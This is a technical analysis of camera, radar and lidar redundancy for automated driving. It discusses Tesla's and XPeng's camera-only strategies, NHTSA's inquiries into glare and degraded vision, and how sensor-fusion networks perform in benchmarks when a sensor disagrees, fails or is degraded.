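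Small differences in speed are harder for cameras to measure. If the vehicle 50 metres ahead starts to brake and the gap closes at 1 metre per second, its image grows by only about five pixels out of 264 in the next second. A radar measures that closing speed immediately. A car relying on cameras alone should therefore leave a longer gap, and it has time to do so during a takeover. Some cars may still have working corner radars as well. Mobileye makes a smaller version of its imaging radar for the corners, with more than 300 channels.

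Mobileye's idea is to have two systems that can each drive the car alone. On the evidence so far, this is much more realistic for the cameras than for the radar. Cameras alone are less likely to be enough if the radar fails on an unlit road, where dipped headlights reach well short of the car's stopping distance at 130 km/h, or in fog, where the cameras are already weak. In fog the car should already be driving slowly or have handed over, but on a dark motorway it may be at full speed.

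### Lost cargo on a clear day

The critics' best objection is that sensors can miss an obstacle even when nothing has failed. Valeo's target of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ missed objects per hour applies to a box 15 cm high and 50 cm wide, which Bradaï says the sensors must detect at 150 metres for a car doing 130 km/h. At the invented rate of one obstacle per 100,000 km, that car meets one every 770 hours, so it can miss only about one in 7,600 and still hit the target. Bradaï, like Mobileye, would split the task between at least two independent paths. If the errors of two paths really are independent, each may miss one in 87, a rate that a maker can test for.

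A camera and a radar count as two paths only for objects that both can detect. They do for cars and lorries, and probably for people standing up. If the radar often misses a 15 cm box, or detects it but filters it out as a manhole cover, the camera has to meet the figure of one in 7,600 almost alone. The independence of light and millimetre waves is real in fog, but it does not help there. Valeo says its Level 3 system for 130 km/h uses both imaging radar and lidar, and it describes lidar as the sensor that solves the lost-cargo problem. In its tests, the lidar put 85 to 136 points on each of four targets at short range and 5 to 12 at long range. The targets included a tyre and a person lying down. The presentation has no matching count for the radar.

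Cost is a weaker reason than it used to be for giving up lidar as a second way to detect small objects. When Mobileye (2024) stopped developing its own lidar, it cited progress with its cameras and radar and an unexpectedly fast fall in the price of other companies' lidars. As lidar gets cheaper, a maker saves less by leaving it out.

Driving more slowly is a better answer, because a car at 60 km/h needs only 28 metres to stop. At that distance, a 0.5° radar beam is about 24 cm wide, and the box covers 0.3° in height and fills several thousand camera pixels. A Level 3 system without lidar can therefore work with far less capable radar in traffic jams than on an open motorway at 130 km/h, the use that contracts for imaging radar are moving towards.

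## The case for cameras alone

Tesla uses neither lidar nor radar. It argues that every automated car has to understand camera images, because signs, traffic lights and lane markings are designed for human eyes, and that a car that understands these images well enough can also work out distance and speed from them. In April 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, told the audience at a company event that they had driven there without "shooting lasers out of your eyes". Asterisk quotes him calling lidar a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress". On this view, lidar measures distance but doesn't solve the harder problem of understanding the scene.

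Elon Musk adds that extra sensors do harm. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025, in a post quoted by Electrek (2025). A single type of sensor gives the software one consistent input. The argument is much weaker if the software can judge which sensor to trust in which conditions. Musk's example was poor. He wrote that conflicting sensors kept Waymo's cars off highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo was already testing there with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo began highway service later that year, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk once said Waymo's robotaxis can't drive on highways*.

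Tesla's arguments about cost and data support each other, because cheap sensors can go into every car, and every car can then record rare events for training. By Asterisk's figures for 2019, Tesla's sensors and computer added perhaps $2,000 to a car, compared with more than $100,000 for a Waymo, and Tesla had over a billion miles of data, compared with Waymo's 10 million. Tesla has since said its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, in a post quoted in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. That is about 200 million miles a day, so the fleet meets an event that happens once every 100 million miles about twice a day.

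No competitor with a few thousand cars can match that. But this advantage does not justify the conclusion in Tesla's post that the software can handle any strange situation "no matter how rare". The car's software has to flag an event as worth uploading, and if glare turns the image white, the recording contains little about what was behind the glare.

XPeng makes a milder case. Its chairman, He Xiaopeng, says cars no longer need lidar, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG's He Xiaopeng*. His colleague Liu Xianming added that whether lidar is needed depends on each maker's technical approach. One practical reason to leave lidar out, according to InsideEVs, is that adding it to an AI system designed without it can mean re-engineering the whole system. Gasgoo credits XPeng's GX model with "multi-sensor fusion", however, so the company's "pure vision" cars may still have radar, which makes XPeng a less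 certain example of cameras alone.

### How Tesla and XPeng removed sensors

In September 2016 Tesla announced that radar, until then a supplement to the camera, would become the primary sensor of its Autopilot driver assistance (Fortune 2016). But in May 2021 it said it would remove radar from Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. That summer a new version of its Full Self-Driving software ran on cameras alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Tesla dropped radar from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Its *Disable Front Radar Sensor* lists the steps for technicians to unplug the radar in older cars.

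Tesla began building cars without ultrasonic sensors in October 2022. According to its statement, reproduced by Electrek (2022), an occupancy network replaced them. The network divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates from video which ones are occupied. It does not have to identify the objects in them, which is Tesla's answer to the argument that only lidar can detect things the software has never learned to recognise.

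Some of Tesla's engineers opposed the removal of radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation in which former employees described more crashes and near misses afterwards. Tesla claims that the Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their safety ratings without radar, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles*. Both accounts could be true, since ratings come from standardised tests and the employees described everyday driving. Tesla capped automatic steering at 75 mph (120 km/h) in cars without radar until May 2022, which suggests that the change had drawbacks at first.

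Tesla may have briefly returned to radar. Asterisk reports that in late 2023 the company added a high-resolution radar to its newer hardware and fed the data into its driving network. However, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), for which the regulator reviewed Tesla documents, describes Full Self-Driving as relying exclusively on cameras. Musk also wrote in 2025 that Tesla had turned its radars off. The new radar was probably a trial that never became part of the product.

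XPeng fitted lidar to its P5 saloon and G6 SUV, but on 10 July 2024 He Xiaopeng announced the P7+ without it, according to Global China EV's *XPeng ditches LiDAR to join Tesla's pure vision ADAS*. Ren's *Xpeng bets on Eagle Eye technology to enhance autonomous driving* reports his claim that the replacement, a camera system named Eagle Eye, collects information more accurately than the lidar in the older models. The claim is believable for detail and colour but not for distance, which lidar measures to within centimetres.

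### Distance from images

A camera records the direction light comes from, so software has to infer how far it travelled. One method compares two cameras. An object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift *d*, in pixels, gives the distance

*Z* = *fB* / *d*

where *B* is the gap between the cameras and *f* is the focal length in pixels. If the software misjudges the shift by Δ*d*, the distance is wrong by about

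Δ*Z* = *Z*² Δ*d* / (*fB*)

The error therefore quadruples when the distance doubles. The table assumes a matching error of a quarter of a pixel and two cameras 10 cm apart with the 30° lens described earlier, for which *f* is about 7,300 pixels.

| Distance | Shift between the images | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 29 pixels | 0.2 m |
| 50 m | 15 pixels | 0.9 m |
| 100 m | 7.3 pixels | 3.4 m |
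| 150 m | 4.9 pixels | 7.7 m |
| 250 m | 2.9 pixels | 21 m |

Tesla's real cameras are less well suited to this. According to Asterisk, its three forward cameras have different focal lengths, so software can match their images only where the views overlap, and only as finely as the coarser lens allows. If heat or vibration twists one camera by a hundredth of a degree, the shift changes by 1.3 pixels, and the object at 150 metres seems to be at 119 or 203 metres. Software can correct this continuously by checking very distant objects, which should show no shift.

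A moving car can also compare images over time. At 130 km/h it covers 18 metres in half a second, a far wider gap than 10 cm. The same quarter-pixel error then produces a distance error of about 5 metres for a stationary point that is 1 metre to the side of the car's path and 150 metres away in the first image, or about half a metre if the point is 75 metres away. The method fails for a point exactly on the car's path, which does not shift between images, and for a vehicle travelling at the car's own speed, which looks the same in every image however far away it is.

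The German engineer Ernst Dickmanns ran into this problem in the 1990s, when his camera-guided Mercedes saloons drove on motorways at up to 130 km/h. According to Asterisk, if another car cut in sharply, the software needed several images to work out where it was. Modern neural networks estimate the distance in the meantime from learned cues, such as an object's usual size. Engineers can train them on recorded clips, because the later images, taken as the car drove past an object, show how far away it was in the earlier ones.

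When an object is clearly visible, the error in a camera's distance estimate matters less than critics claim, because a car can allow for an error of 7.7 metres by braking only a fifth of a second earlier. The greater danger is that the software does not find an object at all. Comparing images requires detail that appears in both, and the blank side of a white trailer against a bright sky has very little.

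### Detecting blindness

A dazzled or fogged camera keeps sending well-formed images, so the car needs a separate function to detect when they have become useless. According to NHTSA, Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to remove radar in mid-2021. In its letter, NHTSA names two versions of part of the system, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Its questions about training data, thresholds and false alarms suggest that both are classifiers, networks trained on labelled examples of fog, glare and dust to score how badly an image is impaired. Above some threshold, the system warns the driver or hands over control.

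Setting the threshold is difficult because bad conditions are rare. Suppose one minute of driving in a thousand is seriously impaired, and the classifier catches 95% of those minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. In a thousand minutes it gives about one correct warning and ten false ones. Drivers soon ignore such a system or complain about it, so the maker has a strong incentive to raise the threshold. The system then misses more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections, and whether those changes made the system miss more.

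A car can also check for things that ought to be visible, such as lane markings 100 metres ahead or a sign gantry on the map. If the cameras can't find them, visibility is probably poor. But an empty road can look the same as one where dust hides a stopped lorry. Radar would distinguish the two, because an echo from a vehicle that the cameras have missed is direct evidence that they are failing. A car with only cameras has to judge from their images whether they are working. NHTSA, which is investigating crashes in poor visibility, found that the system often gave no alert until immediately before impact.

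Tesla has given NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency's letter links to the limits of camera-only sensing. The contents are not public, so the title proves little, but NHTSA wants the test records behind the document.

### Raw photon counts

Tesla's main answer on glare is that it does not blind the company's cameras. When an analyst raised the problem on an earnings call in April 2025 (transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*), Musk replied that Tesla bypasses the image signal processor, which turns a camera chip's readings into a picture for human viewers, and gives the neural network the "direct photon count". He said that with this method "you can drive pretty much straight at the sun".

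This is physically plausible up to a point. Suppose that during one exposure a pixel collects 2,000 electrons from the road surface, a neighbouring pixel collects 1,000 from a dark car, and scattered sunlight adds 100,000 to each. The readings are 102,000 and 101,000. An ordinary picture would show both as white, but the raw data contains the difference of 1,000. Random variation in the light adds noise of about 450 electrons to the difference between two pixels, so one pair gives only a weak signal. But the back of a car at 150 metres covers about 6,300 pixels, and averaging over them makes the car stand out clearly.

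If a pixel can hold only 50,000 electrons, however, both pixels fill up and the difference between them is lost. XPeng addresses this with a chip in which each pixel has extra storage for overflow charge. According to TechNode (2024), He Xiaopeng said XPeng would be the first in the industry to use it. Dirt on the windscreen is a problem for both companies because it scatters sunlight in streaks and patches that the network has to distinguish from real edges.

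Musk also said that Tesla's cameras probably see slightly better in fog than the average person. That may be true, but people see badly in fog. When visibility is 50 metres, a car 150 metres away keeps about 0.01% of its contrast. If each pixel collects 10,000 electrons, averaging over all 6,300 pixels the car covers still leaves the signal no stronger than the noise.

Tesla has shown pictures but not measurements. On 9 May 2026 Musk posted a washed-out image next to a clear one processed by Tesla's AI, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026). The pair shows that the raw data contains more than an ordinary picture does, but not how far away the system detects a stopped car in such light or how often it misses one. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep a presentation on the method secret,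 arguing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm.

In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced the method or which cars had it. It has since asked for a technical description, the differences between hardware versions and all test results. Tesla has until 23 September to provide the test results and the list of software versions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The hardware version matters to owners because low sun causes more trouble on the older Hardware 3 computer, according to InsideEVs' *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better*.

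### Several cameras, one sun

Tesla's cars have eight external cameras with overlapping views, which gives them hardware redundancy but not diverse redundancy. The table compares what each kind of redundancy can do.

| Event | Overlapping camera | Second computer | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera's connector comes loose | takes over | no help | keeps distance and speed |
| One computer stops | no help | takes over | no help |
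| Dirt on one lens | takes over if it has a clean window | no help | keeps distance and speed |
| Low sun ahead | little help | no help | keeps distance and speed |
| Dense fog or dust | no help | no help | keeps distance and speed |
| Software misreads a clear image | little help if the same network reads it | no help if it runs the same software | may detect the object |

Overlapping cameras protect well against a fault such as a loose connector. If each of two forward cameras fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that the second fails in the 19 seconds after the first is about one in two million. That calculation assumes independent failures, so it does not apply to glare. Glare that dazzles one forward camera is very likely to dazzle its neighbour behind the same windscreen. Different lenses help a little, since the sun may be inside the wide camera's view but outside the narrow one's.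 The car can still keep its lane using the side and rear cameras, but none of them can detect an obstacle ahead.

A Level 3 car with cameras alone would therefore have to avoid glare rather than drive through it. Software can use the time, the map and the car's heading to calculate minutes ahead that the road will turn towards a low sun, and ask the driver to take over first. A camera with the 30° lens, aimed at the horizon, has the sun in its picture when the sun is less than about 8° high and within 15° of straight ahead. In Frankfurt the sun stays that low for about 50 minutes after sunrise in March and 70 minutes in late December, and for the same time before sunset. Drivers who commute towards the sun would lose the feature when they most want it.

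Dust clouds and fog banks come without such warning, and cameras could not guide the car through the 524 metres it might still have to drive. Even if the car braked at once, it would cover most of its 163-metre braking distance without usable images. Raw photon counts could weaken this objection for glare if Tesla's unpublished tests show good results, but they cannot do so for dense fog.

### With and without a driver

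Critics also dispute the comparison with human drivers. Asterisk points out that people use hearing and their sense of movement as well as sight, and that their eyes use a separate set of cells in the dark. A dazzled driver can also lower the visor or move their head, which a camera fixed to the car cannot do. Tesla has good replies to some of this. Its cameras cover every direction at once and never tire, and the cars it prepared for driverless service in Austin, Texas, also process sound to detect sirens. But on the April 2025 call Musk said both that cameras with neural networks would have "the same strengths and weaknesses" as people and that an automated car must be meaningfully safer than a human driver. For both to hold, the car's safety advantage would have to come from better attention and judgement alone.

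Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo makes a more practical objection, that a single leaf on a sensor can bring a robot to a full stop. He also says the current price of lidar has "a fairly short shelf life". Electrek has heard that a complete Waymo car will soon cost about $60,000. Tesla's Cybercab went on sale in November 2026 for $29,990 (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Tesla's cost advantage is still large, but much smaller than the one it claimed for its sensors in 2019.

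These objections matter much less for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software in customers' cars, because it is a Level 2 system and the driver watching the road is the backup. Tesla's driverless taxis depend on the far stronger claim that cameras are enough with nobody watching. In August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be running without human supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

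The taxis also have limits that fit the critics' case. In October Tesla extended the Austin service from 10 pm to 11 pm. According to Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac". By restricting the hours, Tesla in effect admits that its cameras have a performance limitation, though this is a legitimate way to handle one.

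Neither company is building a conventional Level 3 system. XPeng plans to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4 because it regards Level 3 as a compromise, according to KrASIA. Musk said on the April 2025 call that Tesla would gradually relax its demands on the driver's attention. On the same call Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that when one computer fails in a customer's car, the car prompts the driver to take over, which he called unacceptable for the driverless service. When a user later asked on social media whether drivers could text while the system was on, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

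A driver who texts in a Level 2 car is using it as if it were Level 3. The car is not required to keep driving safely for ten seconds while the driver looks up. According to NHTSA's letter, in 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime.

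## What sensor fusion does when sensors disagree or one is lost

Elon Musk's question about which sensor wins when they conflict has no fixed answer. The value of a measurement depends on the sensor, the conditions and the object, so fusion software has to reweigh the sensors in every situation. In recent experiments, adding a sensor usually improved the car's perception of the road by a wide margin. But when the software weighted a sensor badly, perception was sometimes worse than with one good sensor alone.

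### Weighing a disagreement

Suppose the software estimates a 1% chance of an obstacle in the lane, or odds of 1 to 99. The camera then detects nothing, but the radar detects something. The software multiplies the odds by each result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if there is an obstacle divided by its probability if the lane is clear.

If the camera misses one obstacle in five and detects nothing on almost every clear road, its ratio is 0.2. If the radar detects 90% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 1.8% of clear roads, its ratio is 50. The new odds are

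1/99 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.10

which is a chance of about 9%. A radar that often responds to harmless metal, such as manhole covers, might give a false alarm on 45% of clear roads. Its ratio is then only 2, and the chance of an obstacle is 0.4%.

If glare from low sun makes the camera miss nine obstacles in ten, its failure to detect anything is weak evidence that the road is clear, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. The table gives the chance of an obstacle in each case.

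| | Radar with few false alarms (ratio 50) | Radar with many false alarms (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with a clear view (ratio 0.2) | 9% | 0.4% |
| Dazzled camera (ratio 0.9) | 31% | 1.8% |

Whether the car should brake also depends on how bad each mistake is. If a collision is *k* times as bad as needless emergency braking, the car should brake when the odds of an obstacle exceed 1/*k*. With *k* at 20 the threshold is 0.05, so the car brakes for the good radar but not the poor one, in both kinds of light. If the maker set *k* at 5, the car would not brake in the 9% case.

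A lower threshold avoids more collisions but causes more needless braking. If 100 of 10,000 situations like this one involve a real obstacle, the camera with a clear view misses 20 of them, and the radar detects 18 of those 20. A car that brakes whenever only the radar detects something reacts to those 18 obstacles but also brakes needlessly 178 times, about ten times per obstacle. With the poor radar, it brakes needlessly 4,455 times for the same 18 obstacles.

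On an open motorway, the starting chance of an obstacle is far below 1%. If it is one in 10,000, the good radar and the clear camera together raise it to only 0.1%. This is why designers of early cruise control ignored stationary echoes, and why phantom braking is hard to eliminate even with good sensors. Slowing gently is less disruptive than emergency braking, so it makes sense when an obstacle is less likely, and it gives the sensors time for more measurements.

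A third sensor can resolve the disagreement. If a lidar has a likelihood ratio of 20 when it detects an object and 0.1 when it does not, a detection raises the 9% probability to 67% and a non-detection lowers it to 1%. A two-out-of-three vote would also trigger braking after a lidar detection, but it gives a dazzled camera the same weight as a clear one. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent.

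### Raw data, features or object lists

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes early, mid-level and late fusion by how much each sensor's data is processed before the software combines it.

Early fusion feeds raw or lightly processed data from all the sensors into one network, which preserves faint evidence. Suppose the camera and the radar each pick up a weak, independent hint that is 12 times as likely when an obstacle is present as when it is absent. If the chance of an obstacle was 1% beforehand, either hint alone raises it to 11%, but together they raise it to 59%. The weakness of early fusion is that the network was trained on data in which every sensor was present. When one sensor is lost, the network receives input unlike its training data, and there is no separate result from the other sensors to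 use instead.

In mid-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor turns that sensor's data into features, which are numbers describing what is at each place. The software usually puts the features from all the sensors on one overhead map of the surroundings, and further layers detect objects from that map. Waymo's system, which has a separate network for each sensor type, broadly follows this pattern. Mid-level fusion keeps much of the faint evidence. If a sensor fails, its features on the map go blank, but the later layers still process the blank values as if they were measurements.

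In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and a last step compares and combines the lists. The separate safety checks in BMW's Level 3 system work this way. If one sensor fails, the other lists are unaffected. But each list leaves out faint evidence before the comparison. If the software lists only objects with at least a 20% chance of being real, an obstacle with an 11% chance from each of two sensors appears on neither list.

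Some designs look like late fusion but lack its main advantage, which is that each sensor can detect obstacles independently. In CenterFusion, a camera-radar network described in *CLOCs-R* (2026), the camera finds the objects and the radar then corrects their distance and speed. Adding radar sharply reduced the errors in speed but hardly increased the number of objects found, because radar can only refine what the camera has already found. If low sun hides a stopped lorry from the camera, the network has no object to match with the radar echo, so it misses the lorry.

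### Sensor sets on the same benchmark

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision. A detector gives each reported object a confidence score. Lowering the score needed to count lets the detector find more of the real objects, but it also reports more false ones. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and average precision is its average over the whole range from finding few of the real objects to finding all of them. The mean over several object types is the mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100.

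*Sparse4D-Radar* (2026) reports results for all three sensor types on OmniHD-Scenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras, six imaging radars and a 128-line lidar. The test covers 3,600 moments and objects up to 60 metres ahead or behind.

| Sensors | mAP, all scenes | mAP, night and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging radar | 24.9 | 29.8 |
| Cameras | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| Cameras and imaging radar | 47.6 | 48.4 |
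| Lidar, 32 lines | 57.2 | 57.1 |
| Lidar, 128 lines | 61.2 | 60.0 |

Cameras and radar are each weak alone and far better together, which is strong evidence against the idea that a second sensor mainly adds confusion. Lidar alone still finds objects better than the combination, even with an older and much simpler network that has 5 million adjustable parameters, compared with 55 million for the best camera-radar network. *Sparse4D-Radar* concludes that cameras and radar can replace lidar because they do better on a combined score that also counts errors in speed, which averaged 0.3 m/s for them and 1.9 m/s for the lidar network. The conclusion is fair for measuring speed but not for finding objects.

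The differences between cameras and radar grow with distance. *QSRadar* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors with and without imaging radar on MAN TruckScenes, a dataset recorded from lorries. The table shows average precision for cars.

| Distance | Cameras | Cameras and imaging radar |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 74.6 | 88.5 |
| 25–50 m | 32.2 | 73.9 |
| 50–100 m | 6.8 | 68.6 |
| 100–150 m | 0.2 | 58.9 |

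Errors in estimating distance probably account for much of the poor last camera figure. The benchmark counts a car as found only if the detector places its centre within a set distance of its true position, at most 4 metres. The pair of cameras in the earlier example, with an error of 7.7 metres at 150 metres, would therefore fail at that range even if it recognised every car. The network also used images only 960 pixels wide, a quarter of the width that Bosch's current cameras record. The result shows that this network could not place distant cars accurately enough for the benchmark, but it does not show whether a camera could notice them in time to brake.

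*CLOCs-R* reports that cameras and radar have also beaten lidar: in its developers' tests, CRN, a camera-radar network from 2023, outperformed a lidar network on cars 30 to 100 metres away. The tests used nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore. Its lidar has only 32 lines, so few points land on a distant car. However, the 67 best detectors in the dataset's overall ranking in 2025 all used lidar, according to *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025).

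Real bad weather is rarer in such datasets, but K-Radar includes recordings in fog, rain, sleet and snow. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) used it to test CRN as designed and with an added lidar. It also tested L4DR, which uses lidar and imaging radar but no cameras. The table shows average precision for saloon cars up to 72 metres ahead.

| Weather | Cameras and radar (CRN) | Cameras, radar and lidar (CRN) | Radar and lidar (L4DR) |
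|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 39.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Fog | 66.3 | 87.1 | 89.7 |
| Rain | 40.0 | 67.1 | 78.2 |
| Sleet | 32.4 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Heavy snow | 40.4 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| All conditions | 41.5 | 66.4 | 77.5 |

Lidar helped in every kind of weather, though much less in sleet and heavy snow. The gain in fog is physically plausible at the distances tested. With 300 metres of visibility, an echo from 72 metres away keeps about a quarter of its strength, which is easily enough to detect a car. Fog is a problem for lidar at 150 metres, beyond the range of this test.

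The comparison is weaker evidence against cars without lidar for two reasons. CRN was built for older radars, so Park and colleagues discarded the height measurements, the main advantage of imaging radar. The rows also can't be compared with one another, since no camera-radar system should do better in fog than in normal weather. The foggy recordings were presumably easier in other ways.

### When one sensor is missing

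In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) removed one of the inputs from networks that combine cameras and lidar. BEVFusion, a common mid-level design, scored 66.9 mAP on nuScenes with both sensors and 56.2 without cameras. Without lidar it scored 0.0, although all six cameras were still working, while a camera-only network scored 32.6 on the same data.

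The researchers attribute this partly to training. Lidar is so informative about position that the network relies on it and never learns to locate objects from images alone. The blank lidar features also corrupt the combined map. Six other fusion networks in the comparison fell to 0.1 or below in the same test. Some designs, such as SparseFusion, cannot run at all with an input missing (*CrossRay3D*, 2025).

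A Level 3 car with such a network would have no usable detections during the 19 seconds after its lidar failed, so its maker would need a separate system for that case, such as the backup channels described earlier. This is the strongest evidence for Musk's side of the argument, because adding a sensor created a new way to fail. But the failure results from designing the network so that it cannot work without lidar, and engineers can choose a different design.

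Camera-radar networks vary just as much. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) presents a network called SIFormer and compares it with two others on View-of-Delft, a Dutch city dataset with imaging radar. The last two rows show networks that use a single type of sensor.

| Network | Both sensors | Radar only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFormer | 63.3 | 46.2 | 17.2 |
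| SGDet3D | 59.8 | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| LXL | 56.4 | 41.7 | 1.8 |
| Dedicated radar network | – | 46.3 | – |
| Dedicated camera network | – | – | 14.2 |

SGDet3D scores only 3.5 points below SIFormer when both sensors work, but it retains less than half as much as SIFormer when the camera fails. A buyer or regulator who knew only the scores with both sensors could not tell how differently the two perform after a fault. SIFormer comes close to the ideal, since with either sensor alone it does about as well as a network built for that sensor.

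In this dataset, fusion retains far more of its score with radar alone than with the camera alone. This differs from the common description of radar as a supplement to the camera, probably because of the type of radar used. In nuScenes, whose older radars return few points and no height, fusion depends more on the camera.

### When a sensor delivers bad data

Zhou and colleagues tested a harder case than a missing input, in which the sensor still delivers data. They blurred the front camera's images in nuScenes, as dirt on the lens might, and left the radar data untouched. CRN's mAP fell from 47.3 to 35.3. Several other kinds of strong blur also left it at about 35, probably because the front camera had become useless and the remaining score came from the other five cameras. If so, the loss for the road ahead was much larger than the drop in the overall score. In a network that estimates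 distance from camera and radar together, the average error grew from 2 to more than 10 metres.

Tampering with the radar had little effect. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered CRN's score by less than two points, and adding ghost points equal to half the original number lowered it by less than four. The networks detect objects mostly from the images and discard radar points that match none of them. This filtering protects against phantom braking caused by ghost echoes, but it also discards the one measurement that could reveal a stopped lorry hidden by glare. The trade-off is the same as in the odds example, except that here the network learned its threshold from data in which the camera was almost always right.

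Adding a camera can make a fusion network perform worse when weather blocks the camera's view. Park and colleagues sorted K-Radar's recordings by how much snow, rain or fog covered the image. Where the image was clear, adding a camera raised the score of L4DR, a radar-lidar network, from 77.0 to 81.5. Where the weather hid everything, adding it lowered L4DR's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and that of another radar-lidar network, 3D-LRF, from 38.8 to 25.4.

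Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with cameras and lidar in simulated weather. The table shows mAP at the harshest of five levels, except for snow, where it shows the second-harshest because every network scored almost zero at the harshest.

| Simulated condition | Cameras | Lidar | Both (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| Low sun | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Night | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
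| Fog | 17.1 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rain | 14.9 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |

The three columns come from different networks, so differences of a few points mean little. In fog, the fused network did far better than either sensor alone, which suggests that each sensor picked up some of what the other missed. In snow it did worse than lidar alone, and so did the six other fused networks in the test, all of which had beaten lidar by at least ten points in clear conditions.

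Sensors can also drift out of alignment. Possenti and colleagues list vibration, temperature changes and timing errors among the causes. SIFormer's score barely fell when its developers misplaced the camera relative to the radar by up to 2° and 20 cm, but it fell by about seven points at 5° and 50 cm. The test reached only 51 metres, where an error of 2° shifts an object by 1.8 metres. At 150 metres the same error shifts it by 5.2 metres, which is more than the width of a lane, so a network that tolerates a 2° error in a city could put a stopped car in the wrong lane on a motorway. Similarly, at 130 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second between two sensors puts the same stationary object in two places 3.6 metres apart.

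### Training for failure

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which hides one sensor from the network during part of its training. Applied crudely, it can greatly reduce performance. When Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion this way, its score with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1, and it still scored only 12.1 without lidar.

They then changed the order of training. The network first learned to detect objects from cameras alone. Next they froze that part and trained the layers that combine the sensors, hiding the lidar in a quarter of the examples and the cameras in another quarter. Finally, they briefly trained the whole network. It scored 68.3 with both sensors, 63.6 without cameras and 32.8 without lidar. The extra parts add only 3% to the network's size.

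The score without lidar is almost identical to that of the camera-only network (32.6). Training can therefore prevent the collapse, but the network then performs roughly as well as the remaining sensors would alone. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports the same imbalance in another network trained with dropout, which kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar.

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each part of an image is. Park and colleagues labelled recordings as clean, partly covered or fully covered, and used the labels to train a network that scores each part of an image from 0 to 1. The software then weakens features from low-scoring areas. With this addition, the camera no longer harmed L4DR in the fully covered recordings, where L4DR scored 59.0 with or without the camera, and the overall score rose from 77.5 to 82.0. In effect, the reliability score works like the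 changing likelihood ratio for the dazzled camera, but is set separately for each part of the image.

When the network had to learn the weights from its detection results alone, without the labels, L4DR did worse than with no weights at all. *Sparse4D-Radar* reports a similar result. Its more elaborate version, which includes a learned weighting between camera and radar, scored slightly higher than the basic version overall but slightly lower at night and in rain, where it should have helped most. Networks learn poorly when to rely less on a sensor if their training data contains few examples of unreliable sensor data.

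*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that leading networks for labelling each lidar point by object type score 5 to 16 points lower when one sensor is corrupted. In a test of sensor failure, a version that estimates reliability lost 1.2 points, while a competing network lost about 5.

When a sensor drops out briefly, software can predict the missing data from what the sensors recorded just before. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, tested this by randomly dropping each sensor's data in 30% of frames, so that cameras and lidar were both missing in about one frame in eleven. The detection network CMT fell from 70.1 to 42.9 mAP, and adding a module that predicts the missing features from the previous six frames raised the score to 58.8. Such predictions help the software follow a car that the sensors have already detected, but they can't include a tyre that has just come into view,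 so the method can't make up for a sensor that has failed permanently.

### What the scores leave out

Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car must use one threshold when deciding whether to brake. Two detectors with the same average precision can miss very different numbers of obstacles at the threshold the manufacturer chooses.

The test sets are also too small to measure rare misses. A car that is allowed to miss one piece of lost cargo in 7,600, the figure derived earlier from Valeo's target, would have to pass about 23,000 separate encounters without a miss to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. The OmniHD-Scenes test has 3,600 moments, and its four categories (cars, large vehicles, pedestrians and riders) do not include lost cargo. In one respect the scores are too harsh, because they count each moment separately, and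 a car that misses an object in one image may detect it a tenth of a second later.

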